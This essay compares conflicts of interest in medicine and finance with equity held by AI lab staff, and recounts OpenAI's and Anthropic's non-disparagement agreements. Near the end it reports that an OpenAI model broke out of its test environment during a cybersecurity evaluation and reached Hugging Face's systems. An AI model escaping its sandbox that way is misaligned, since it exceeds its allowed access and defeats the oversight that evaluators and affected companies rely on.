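The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, asks committees of outside experts to vote on them. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analyses the votes of 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. If half of the members without ties backed a drug, about 60 per cent of those with ties only to its maker would do so, as would about 83 per cent of those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone.

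Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with none. This is consistent with self-interest, since someone who earns money from every company has less reason to care which one wins. The result would also fit the earlier distinction between owning one lab's stock and owning an index fund. But the odds ratio for members with several ties was 1.16, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the two groups may not really differ. Companies may also give exclusive roles to the experts who most admire their products.

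Another analysis of FDA committees, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found mixed results. Conflicts under the FDA's own narrow definition were associated with slightly more votes for approval, while conflicts under a broader definition were associated with significantly fewer. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their finances did.

### The case for keeping the ties

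Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist who writes for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in three 2015 essays in the journal that suspicion of industry went further than the evidence supported. Companies and academic doctors develop treatments together, and rules that keep them apart also have drawbacks for patients. Prescribing a promoted drug more often is harmful only if the drug is the wrong choice, and studies of prescribing rarely show whether it was.

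Excluding people with financial conflicts can reduce a committee's expertise, because the people who know most about a drug have often been hired by its maker. An earlier version of *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, the study of FDA committee votes, reports that the committees' average expertise dropped sharply when Congress effectively excluded members with financial conflicts.

Even the evidence of bias is weaker in some areas than the tobacco reviews suggest. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review in which guidelines by authors with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the product, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.69, which is consistent with either a substantial bias or none.

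Three former senior editors of the same journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied to Rosenbaum in the *BMJ*. They pointed out that judges are expected to step aside from cases in which they have money at stake, without anyone first having to prove that a particular judge would rule unfairly. Salomeh Keyhani, the senior researcher on Ahn's study, accepted that the study couldn't prove causation, but told Wood in *Conflicting Results* that it would be "naive to think financial ties have no impact on an investigator".

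Rosenbaum's critics are more convincing on who should bear the burden of proof when an independent expert is available. Her argument is strongest when none is available, because excluding everyone with a financial stake then removes knowledge as well as bias. In that case, checking their work independently seems more sensible than banning them.

### From drug trials to AI labs

Like a drug company, an AI lab chooses which safety tests to run on its own products, designs many of them, and decides which results to publish. These choices seem to matter most for biased evidence. If withholding unfavorable results is the main problem, as Oostrom's estimates suggest, the published evidence could be misleading even if every engineer at a lab judged her own test honestly. Paying engineers in cash instead of equity would not fix that. Registering tests before anyone knows the results might help, but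 AI safety has no public registry comparable to the one for clinical trials.

The shareholding studies apply less directly to AI labs. Nearly everyone at Anthropic owns equity, so nobody can compare its shareholders with similar colleagues who own no shares, as Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado could with trials. Lab employees' stakes are also much larger than a doctor's consulting fees and are usually in one company, which makes the employees more like the FDA advisers tied to a single sponsor. Unlike drug researchers, who seldom take the drugs they study, AI researchers would themselves be harmed by a catastrophe.

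Medicine also has better ways of catching a biased judgment. A university can buy Prozac and test it without Eli Lilly's permission, but outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the lab gives them access. Antidepressant trials measure patients on an agreed scale, but sponsored researchers' conclusions still diverged from their results. Researchers have no agreed scale for the chance that a future model escapes human control, so a lab employee who wants to be optimistic about that risk has far more room for bias than a psychiatrist counting how many patients got better.

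## Studies of equity pay, risk-taking and silence in finance and business

The medical studies did not record the size of researchers' stakes. American public companies must disclose what their top executives own, so economists can compare large stakes with small ones. Bank failures and corrections to false accounts also make it easier to see who was too optimistic. But most of this research concerns chief executives, and much of the work on ordinary staff concerns fraud.

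### Why options can reward risk

Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100. The lab can play safe, which leaves the price at $100, or take a gamble that is equally likely to move it to $150 or $50. A shareholder gains nothing from the gamble on average. But an employee with a new option to buy one share at $100 gets nothing if the lab plays safe and gains $25 on average if it gambles. She makes $50 if the price rises and can leave the option unused if it falls.

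An option with a strike price of $3 doesn't reward gambling in this way. It is worth $97 if the lab plays safe and either $147 or $47 if it gambles, which also averages $97. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, point out more generally that options with a strike price far below the share price give much the same incentives as shares. Most of Anthropic's staff options are probably of this kind. The common complaint that options make people reckless applies better to a recent recruit whose strike price is close to the stock's current value.

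Owning shares can even make people cautious. If the employee with $10 million of equity and $1 million of other savings faced the same gamble, she would end up with either $16 million or $6 million. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, she would dislike the gamble as much as a certain loss of $1.2 million.

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however. Suppose an accident destroyed a lab worth $1.5 trillion and did $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, who could recover nothing from the bankrupt company. The shareholders would bear only 13 per cent of the total loss. Even an ordinary share resembles an option in this way, because other people bear the losses beyond the company's value.

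*Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2006) measured how much American chief executives stood to gain if their company's share price became more volatile. Where they stood to gain more, companies spent more on research and development and less on buildings and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more. Causation could also run the other way, because a board that already wants a bold strategy may grant options to encourage it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen tried to separate the two effects statistically and found both.

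The risk these studies measure also differs from the danger at a frontier lab. They count research as risky because its returns are uncertain, which would be as true of a lab's safety research as of its next model. The pattern is less consistent in banking. Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite a 2007 study by Mehran and Rosenberg in which banks that granted their chief executives more options had riskier assets but less debt.

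### Bankers who kept their shares

Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 large American banks and found some evidence that those whose chief executives owned more of the bank did worse in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Many people blamed the crisis on bankers' pay. But if executives had taken too much risk because their interests differed from their shareholders', banks whose chiefs owned more should have done better.

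At the end of 2006, the median bank CEO held $35.6 million of stock and options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured exposure as the number of dollars a CEO gained when the share price rose by 1 per cent. A one-standard-deviation increase, which multiplies exposure by about 4.7, was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Return on equity, an accounting measure of profit, was 10.5 percentage points lower. The percentage of the bank that a CEO owned had no clear relation to its share return, and neither did cash bonuses or sensitivity to volatility after adjustment for the banks' other characteristics.

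More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported selling no shares as prices fell, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no trades that would have protected them from a fall. The average loss on their shares was $31.5 million, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had taken risks they mistakenly believed were good for shareholders.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected in *The Wages of Failure* that losses from the peak are an incomplete measure of how executives fared. They added up what the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks had taken out since 2000.

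| Top five executives, in 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net cash from shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |

Both executive teams made large net gains, even though shareholders who kept their shares throughout the period lost most of their money. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. The banks generally made executives wait five years before selling shares received as pay, but the executives still raised cash from their equity every year.

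Such a pattern can reward a gamble that eventually fails. Suppose an executive with $10 million of shares adopts a risky strategy that doubles the share price, then sells half her shares for $10 million. If the company later collapses, she still has as much as she started with. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" for the view that such incentives led bankers to take excessive risks.

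The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. They argue that the executives had a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster at some unknown date, whether or not they acted on it. But they studied only two banks, both of which had failed, and executives at banks that survived may have sold just as much. Fahlenbrach and Stulz have a much broader sample, but they can't separate the effect of a large stake from the effect of being the kind of person who keeps one. A chief executive who was optimistic about mortgages would have bought more of them for the bank and kept more of its shares.

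The results apply unevenly to AI researchers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked separately at the four best-paid executives below the chief executive and found no link between their stakes and the bank's performance. A researcher has less say over company strategy than any of these executives, but her fortune may be larger. Only 21 of the 95 bank chief executives held more than $100 million, unadjusted for inflation, compared with Hill's estimate of about 600 Anthropic employees at the listing.

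Cashing out also protects an AI worker from fewer of the dangers than it does a bank executive. If OpenAI failed, its staff would keep the money they have made in tender offers, as Lehman's executives kept what they had cashed out. But that money would be no use to them in a catastrophe that killed them.

### How people misjudge a danger that could ruin them

Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, had 10.8 million shares in the bank in early 2008, which gave him a stronger reason than almost anyone to find out whether it was safe. Those shares lost $931 million in value between their peak and Lehman's bankruptcy filing that September.

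People get very little feedback about the risk of rare disasters, however. Suppose that in January 2000 an executive thought a strategy was equally likely to be safe or to carry a 5 per cent chance of ruin each year. A strategy with that risk has a 70 per cent chance of surviving seven years, so seven good years should raise her confidence that it is safe only from 50 to 59 per cent. The share prices of Bear Stearns and Lehman roughly quadrupled over those seven years, and an executive would have needed unusual discipline to become only slightly more confident. Lehman's pay committee cited the bank's "strong risk controls" when it awarded bonuses for 2007.

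Pay can add to the error without anyone being cynical. In the experiments described earlier, people interpreted ambiguous evidence in favour of the side they were on, and a banker who earns a record bonus each year has a financial interest in one interpretation. The bankers kept their shares, which is good evidence that they were sincere, but their pay could still have influenced what they believed.

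Competition gives people another reason to believe that a risk is acceptable. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that some bank CEOs may have expanded in risky mortgages because they feared investors would punish a bank that didn't grow. People who feel they have to do something anyway are more comfortable believing it is safe. Staff at AI labs that are racing each other are in much the same position.

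AI researchers can learn even less from a run of good luck than bankers, who could at least have studied previous housing crashes. A lab may release a dozen models without a disaster, but each is more capable than the last, so the earlier releases are a poor guide to the next one.

### What executives do when their equity vests

If early cashing out is the problem, executives should behave differently when they are about to be able to sell. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) tested this using the amount of equity due to vest each quarter, which boards had mostly fixed several years earlier, before anyone knew the company's prospects for that quarter. Comparing executives who sold with those who didn't would be misleading, because a chief executive with private bad news might both sell shares and cut investment.

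When more of a chief executive's equity vested, the executive sold more equity and the company's investment grew more slowly. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 of extra equity sales in the same quarter, and with a drop in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2 per cent of the company's assets a year. That drop is $20 million for a company with $10 billion of assets, and about a ninth of what companies invest on average.

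The chief executives' companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters. Analysts raised their own forecasts, and the executives' share sales clustered just after the optimistic announcements. In related work, Edmans and colleagues found that chief executives shift news into the months when their equity vests and away from the months just before and after.

Lower investment could benefit shareholders if chief executives usually spend too much and attention to the share price restrains them. Boards might also have timed the vesting for periods when they expected fewer investment opportunities. Edmans and colleagues got similar results when they counted only grants at least two years old, which makes this timing explanation less likely. They also found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which a general drive for efficiency might have produced. But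 they could observe only how much companies invested, not how well. A follow-up paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), concedes that it is hard to show that such cuts destroy long-term value.

Independent evidence supports the basic link. Ladika and Sautner (2016) studied how investment changed when an accounting rule led companies to vest options early. Edmans and colleagues report that investment fell at the companies that did so.

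An AI researcher can't cut her company's research budget or issue an earnings forecast, so these findings apply mainly to the people who run the labs. Even for them, the direction of the effect is uncertain. Investors currently reward AI companies for growth more than for short-term profit, so an executive who wanted a high share price next quarter might launch a product earlier and spend more. The closest parallel to cutting investment would be shortening safety testing, which takes time now and whose benefits may never be visible.

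Outsiders could check whether Anthropic's launches and good news cluster before the dates when its insiders can sell shares. The result would be weak evidence because Anthropic's employees mostly share the same few dates, whereas Edmans and colleagues could compare many companies with different vesting dates. The date when the most shares become available for sale also follows the annual results, when companies have other reasons to make announcements. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay about two weeks before a large batch of shares was due to become available, which is some evidence against such timing if its leaders expected the delay to hurt the share price.

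### Options for ordinary staff and whistleblowing

The study closest to the situation of lab employees is *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). It examined whether companies that allegedly published false accounts give more stock options to ordinary employees, such as clerks, engineers and sales staff, and whether the options discourage them from reporting the fraud. Employees with options have a reason to stay quiet, since false profits hold up the share price and a scandal would bring it down.

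They began with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011. According to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, the sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 years of alleged misreporting. The comparison group was every company in a standard executive-pay database that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016), a lawyer who writes about corporate governance, gives the main averages.

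| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all stock |
| --- | --- |
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies, before it began | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, while it lasted | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| While it lasted, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| While it lasted, where no employee did | 2.44% |

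Companies with no whistleblower granted employees 78 per cent more options than those with one. Their employees' total option holdings were larger by a similar proportion, at 6.14 per cent of the company compared with 3.47 per cent.

In the university's press release, Rajgopal said that even a small increase in such pay can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing. Call and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, where they called the evidence "circumstantial" (quoted by Posner) because they could not observe why any employee spoke up or stayed silent.

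Part of the pattern may have another explanation. While the misreporting lasted, the companies granted 0.87 percentage points more in options than the comparison group, but 0.55 points of that gap existed before the misreporting began, and only the remaining 0.32 points appeared along with it. Companies that misreport may tend to grant a lot of options anyway. Young, fast-growing companies often do, and they may also be the most tempted to hide a disappointing year.

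Buying silence this way would also be wasteful, because most of the employees who received the options would know nothing about the fraud. At a company worth $5 billion with 5,000 employees, options on an extra 0.32 per cent of the stock would cover $16 million of shares, or $3,200 per employee. A manager who wanted to keep a few accountants quiet could pay them directly, though that would look much worse if it came out. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for more work on employees' motives.

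Simple averages for companies with and without whistleblowers can't separate the effect of options from the effect of company size. Large companies tend to grant a smaller percentage of their stock, and they have more employees who might discover a fraud and report it. The comparison would instead understate the effect of options if they discourage reporting so strongly that some frauds never come to light, because those cases are missing from the sample.

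Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees' option pay rises, companies do more to make their profits look better. They do this more through business decisions, such as when to spend or sell, than through bookkeeping. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link, which was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. These findings make it more plausible that staff options affect conduct, but the study didn't cover whistleblowing.

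Employees who own shares can lose money when a colleague speaks up. *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences* reports that share prices fell by an average of 2.8 per cent, relative to the market, in the five days around a public allegation, and by 7.3 per cent when the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. On a $10 million stake, that is a loss of $280,000 or $730,000.

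### When equity encourages people to speak

A shareholder who can't sell may want someone to expose a fraud before it grows and ruins the company. Whether equity encourages silence could therefore depend on when the holder can sell, which Call and colleagues could not measure.

*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, describes an experiment in which 211 participants were given a story about a fraud. The researchers varied whether the stock options in the story would vest soon and whether they were currently worth anything. When vesting was near, participants were more willing to report the fraud if the options were valuable than if they were worthless, contrary to what simple self-interest might suggest. When vesting was far off, they were more willing to report it if the options were worthless.

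One less admirable reason is that some participants apparently meant to sell their stock before reporting the fraud, which would be insider trading. Half of those who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock, given the chance, once they discovered a fraud. These are only stated intentions, from an unfinished draft, and people may be braver or more honest on a questionnaire than at work. But real employees seem to do something similar. *When Employers Speak Up*, a presentation on fraud lawsuits, cites a 2021 study by Gao and Jia in which employees reduced their holdings while their company was misreporting.

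Scheetz and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which people who were free to sell their stock were less willing to report a fraud than people with restricted stock. That conflicts with the idea that locked-up equity is always what keeps employees quiet. Reporting a fraud early can save a company from a bigger collapse later, which benefits long-term shareholders. This reasoning may not apply to AI, because a warning that leads to a costly safety rule may save the company nothing if the disaster would probably never have happened.

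### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees matter because official watchdogs miss many frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19 per cent, industry regulators 16 per cent, and the media and auditors 14 per cent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American stock markets, exposed 6 per cent. In the later journal version, the employees' share was 17 per cent of 216 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

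Somebody other than an employee exposed the fraud in more than four-fifths of the cases, though some employees must usually have known. Equity is only one possible reason for their silence. A ProMarket report on a 2017 conference about whistleblowing describes people who lost their jobs, their friends and their chances of working in the industry again. Even if Call and colleagues' result is correct, options may be a minor influence compared with the fear of such losses.

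Money does seem to motivate some whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards help explain when employees come forward, based on frauds against the government, where whistleblowers can claim part of the money recovered. But a survey of about 42,000 federal employees, also discussed in ProMarket, found that moral concerns influenced the decision to report wrongdoing more than personal benefit did. The findings may differ because civil servants have secure jobs and own no shares in their employer. Dyck and colleagues also studied only frauds that had come to light, so nobody knows how employees behaved in frauds that stayed hidden.

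### From fraud to lawful but dangerous work

AI researchers differ from the executives studied in most of this research, and Holderness and colleagues warn that findings about executives' equity may not apply to ordinary staff, even within the same company. Call and colleagues did study ordinary staff, but those employees had much less at stake than Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff hold awards over roughly a sixth of their company, compared with about 6 per cent at the misreporting companies that avoided a whistleblower, and Anthropic is worth far more per employee. Anthropic probably granted the equity to recruit and keep people, but it could still discourage criticism even if nobody intended that.

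Fraud is also easier to recognise than an unacceptable risk. An accountant who finds invented sales knows that someone has broken the law and which regulator to tell. A researcher who thinks her lab hasn't tested a model enough may have found nothing illegal, and colleagues she respects may disagree about the same results. She can therefore stay silent without feeling that she has covered anything up, so motivated reasoning can influence her more easily than it can the accountant.

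In another way, an AI researcher can speak up more easily than an employee who reports fraud. The employee has to accuse colleagues of a crime, whereas people at frontier labs, including chief executives, discuss the danger of AI openly. A researcher can say at lunch that she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent without becoming an outcast, but it is harder for her to say that a model due out next month isn't ready.

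If the accountant is right, she can also expect to be proved right when the company eventually has to correct its accounts. But a researcher who warns that a model has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster will look wrong 19 times out of 20, even if her estimate is correct.

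## The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's departure agreements

Leaked documents from 2023 and 2024 show that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI's case is better documented than the fraud cases Call and colleagues studied, where they could only infer why employees with stock options had kept quiet.

### What leavers had to sign

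In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told people who resigned in 2024 that their units would stop vesting on their last day, as happens almost everywhere. It also told them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. Companies often ask departing staff for one, but normally offer severance pay in return. OpenAI offered only the vested units, which its staff thought they already owned.

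The release went well beyond a promise not to sue. An employee who signed it accepted these terms:

- She would make no disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" to anyone. This was a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids a person to criticise a company. It also covered OpenAI's directors, staff and shareholders, and it had no end date.
- She would keep the agreement secret for ever from everyone except her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family, and she would be liable if one of them talked.
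- If she broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages, its legal costs and her equity.
- She gave up any claim that OpenAI had punished her for whistleblowing, and future disputes would go to private arbitration instead of a court.

The offer lapsed after seven days, so departing employees had less time than the 60 days in the letter suggested. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, later reported that OpenAI resisted when departing employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. It told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity".

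The release allowed people to give information to government agencies, obey court orders and use their rights under labour law. A departing employee could therefore have taken a safety concern to an agency, though no US agency had the power to regulate frontier models in 2024. She risked losing her equity if she took the concern to a newspaper.

### The powers in the holding company's papers

Staff held their units through a holding company called Aestas. On 10 April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed its governing agreement, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). The agreement gave OpenAI four powers over the vested units of people who had left.

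| Power | When OpenAI could use it | What the holder could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel units for lack of a release | No signed release within 60 days of leaving | All her units, and any payouts since she left |
| Cancel units after removing the holder | OpenAI decided in good faith that her membership would seriously harm it, or had cause to remove her | All her units, and any payouts since the conduct in question |
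| Buy her out at fair market value | At any time | Future growth |
| Choose who may sell in a tender offer | At every tender offer | The chance to turn units into cash |

Even at fair value, a forced sale could have been expensive for the seller. Investors valued OpenAI at about $80 billion in May 2024 and $500 billion in October 2025, roughly a sixfold increase. Anyone bought out at the earlier value would have missed a somewhat smaller gain per unit, because OpenAI issued new equity in between.

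Exclusion from tender offers was a serious threat because holders also needed OpenAI's consent to transfer their units to anyone, so an excluded holder had nobody to sell to until the company went public. After one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped warning him that it could cancel his units and instead told him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. OpenAI could have carried out that threat and still said truthfully that it had never cancelled anyone's equity.

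### Why this differs from ordinary forfeiture

Under ordinary forfeiture terms, an employee who leaves loses the same amount whether she goes quietly or publicly denounces the company, so the company has no financial hold on her afterward.

OpenAI's terms made departing employees' vested equity depend on what they said after leaving. Under ordinary terms, the engineer with 48,000 options, 34,000 of them vested, would give up $1.12 million in unvested options by resigning. Under terms like OpenAI's, refusing to sign the departure agreement could cost her another $2.72 million in vested options. If she signed, OpenAI could still reclaim her equity if she criticised the company ten years later, and she would have more to lose by speaking as the company became more successful.

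This also undermines the argument that wealth makes people independent. Vested equity can free someone to dissent only if the employer cannot take it back or stop her from selling it.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024 without signing the departure agreement. *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (Gantt) puts the equity he risked at about $1.7 million, and *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo found it hard to value but thought it was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

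Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, losing 85 per cent of one's wealth lowers utility by 1.9 units. The researcher who forfeited $7.5 million by leaving after a year, with $1 million in other savings, lost 1.15 units. So Kokotajlo faced a greater loss of well-being than she did, although far less money was at stake.

He said he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say. That made the choice harder to justify by its results, because he was giving up a known sum for criticism he might never make. One reader asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. Any shareholder with charitable plans could use the same reasoning to justify staying quiet.

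His refusal shows that even a stake this large isn't always enough to keep someone quiet. But most people who accepted OpenAI's terms couldn't tell anyone that they had, so the public heard first from someone who was unusual in refusing them.

### Two Vox reports and OpenAI's retreat

Piper's first report, published by Vox (2024) on 17 May, revealed the lifelong ban on criticism and the threat to vested equity. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When asked whether it was, OpenAI's spokesperson said only, "This statement reflects reality."

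Altman apologised the next day. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and repeated that OpenAI had never used it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

On 22 May Piper published a second report that included the documents. Altman's signature was on the holding company's agreement. The exit letter came from Diane Yoon, the vice-president for staff, and also carried the name of Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. The release had a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman had known after all.

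The signatures don't prove that the chief executive knew about the clause cancelling the units of leavers who didn't sign a release. It is on page 51 of a long legal agreement, and chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. It is harder to see how the company as a whole could have overlooked the threat, since OpenAI spelled it out in a short letter to leavers and its staff repeated it in emails. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

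The argument over what Altman knew continued in court. Twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his accusation is not a court finding.

After the second report, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. It also promised never to take vested equity from people who had not signed, which protected Kokotajlo.

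OpenAI made no equally firm promise about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as current ones and that the company did not expect this to change. But former employees could still have less chance to sell. In the December 2024 tender offer, according to Fortune (2024), each eligible holder could sell up to $10 million of vested stock, with current employees taking priority over former ones if too many people wanted to sell.

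### What an unused threat can buy

OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested units, and no former employee seems to have publicly reported otherwise. This is only limited reassurance, because if a threat persuades almost everyone to sign and keep quiet, the company has almost nobody to punish.

A small chance of enforcement would have been enough to deter a self-interested leaver. In the earlier example, an engineer with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of influencing a safety rule could expect to gain $100 by speaking up. If she had $2 million of vested equity, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing it would cost her $200 in expectation. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected loss would be $100,000. Most people who speak out do so for reasons of conscience, but with equity at risk they have to be willing to lose much more money.

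The terms may not have been enforceable. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a contract requires each side to give something, and that OpenAI was offering people only what they had already earned. The only warning employees had that they would have to promise lifelong silence was a line about signing a general release. The argument rests on general principles of contract law, and its writer had not seen the contracts or researched Californian law. OpenAI could have answered that staff accepted the condition when they received their units, since the Aestas agreement required a release in a form acceptable to the company.

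A departing employee who wanted to settle the question would have had to go to arbitration, where the loser normally paid the winner's legal fees. Few people would take that risk to publish a critical blog post. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The report found that sweeping confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting problems even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

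Secrecy also made the former employees' silence misleading. Suppose 100 people leave a lab, 20 of them think it is reckless, and 10 of those would say so publicly. If the terms deter eight of the 10, outsiders hear from two critics, and the other 98 appear to have no complaint. Outsiders could have given the silence less weight if they had known about the terms, but nobody who had signed was allowed to tell them.

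Nobody knows how many people OpenAI silenced in this way. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated on 30 May 2024 that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. Some of the probable signatories had taken jobs in AI policy or model testing, where they might have had to judge OpenAI. The estimate of 500 looks high, because OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and, under its usual schedule, people who left within a year had no vested units to lose. The five public reports may also be a poor guide to how many people were released, since those with no criticism to make have little reason to announce their release.

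OpenAI also paid nothing for non-disparagement, so it did not have to decide whose silence was worth the money, as a paying company would. It could ask for non-disparagement from every departing employee with vested units, including people whose complaints it could not have foreseen.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about risk, not to punish them by interfering with their vested financial interests, and to provide anonymous ways to report such concerns. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

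The letter contained few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied the claim.

One explanation is that the signatories had nothing more serious to report. Another is that OpenAI had lifted the non-disparagement clauses, which limit opinions, but not the confidentiality agreements, which limit the disclosure of facts. Kokotajlo had never accepted a non-disparagement clause, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He could call OpenAI reckless, and did, but he could not freely disclose the internal evidence that might have persuaded a sceptic. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, which makes even sincere warnings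 easy to dismiss.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 it became known that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that OpenAI had failed to exempt reports of securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get its approval before telling federal authorities anything, and made them give up any reward for whistleblowing.

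The leaked release fits the last allegation better than the first two. OpenAI expressly allowed departing employees to talk to government agencies, but made them waive any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The complaint may have concerned other agreements, such as those employees signed on joining. OpenAI says it has since corrected them.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits imposing an agreement that would stop someone from reporting a securities violation to the SEC. The SEC doesn't have to show that anyone stayed silent. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. That would be about 0.02 per cent of the value of a company worth $80 billion. The rule also doesn't protect an engineer who tells a newspaper that a lawful product is dangerous.

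### Anthropic's severance agreements

Shortly after the letter, a critic wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had paid at least one employee to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted in a reply that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He said former employees were free to disclose that they had signed, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

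McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden disclosure. He explained in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had received cash for signing and had owned no equity that Anthropic could threaten. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and hadn't seriously considered turning down the money. Anthropic released him when he asked. By then he worked at Google DeepMind, and he was the only current lab employee to sign the "right to warn" letter under his own name.

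Nobody alleged that Anthropic had made a claim on vested equity, and McCandlish stated that it never had. Someone who refused Anthropic's offer lost only the severance money, while someone who refused OpenAI's could lose several years' pay that she had already earned. The two arrangements had a similar effect on the public, because a former insider who signed either one stayed quiet and could not explain why.

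Both companies also waited for public pressure before acting. Anthropic started removing its terms ten days after Piper's second report, and it did not disclose that it had used them until after the accusation on LessWrong.

### What the law protects in late 2026

American whistleblower laws protect private-sector employees mostly when they report specific kinds of lawbreaking. The "right to warn" letter, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, objected that many of the risks that worried its signatories were "not yet regulated". Federal civil servants have broader protection, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

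Sayidali and colleagues give a recent example of the gap. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

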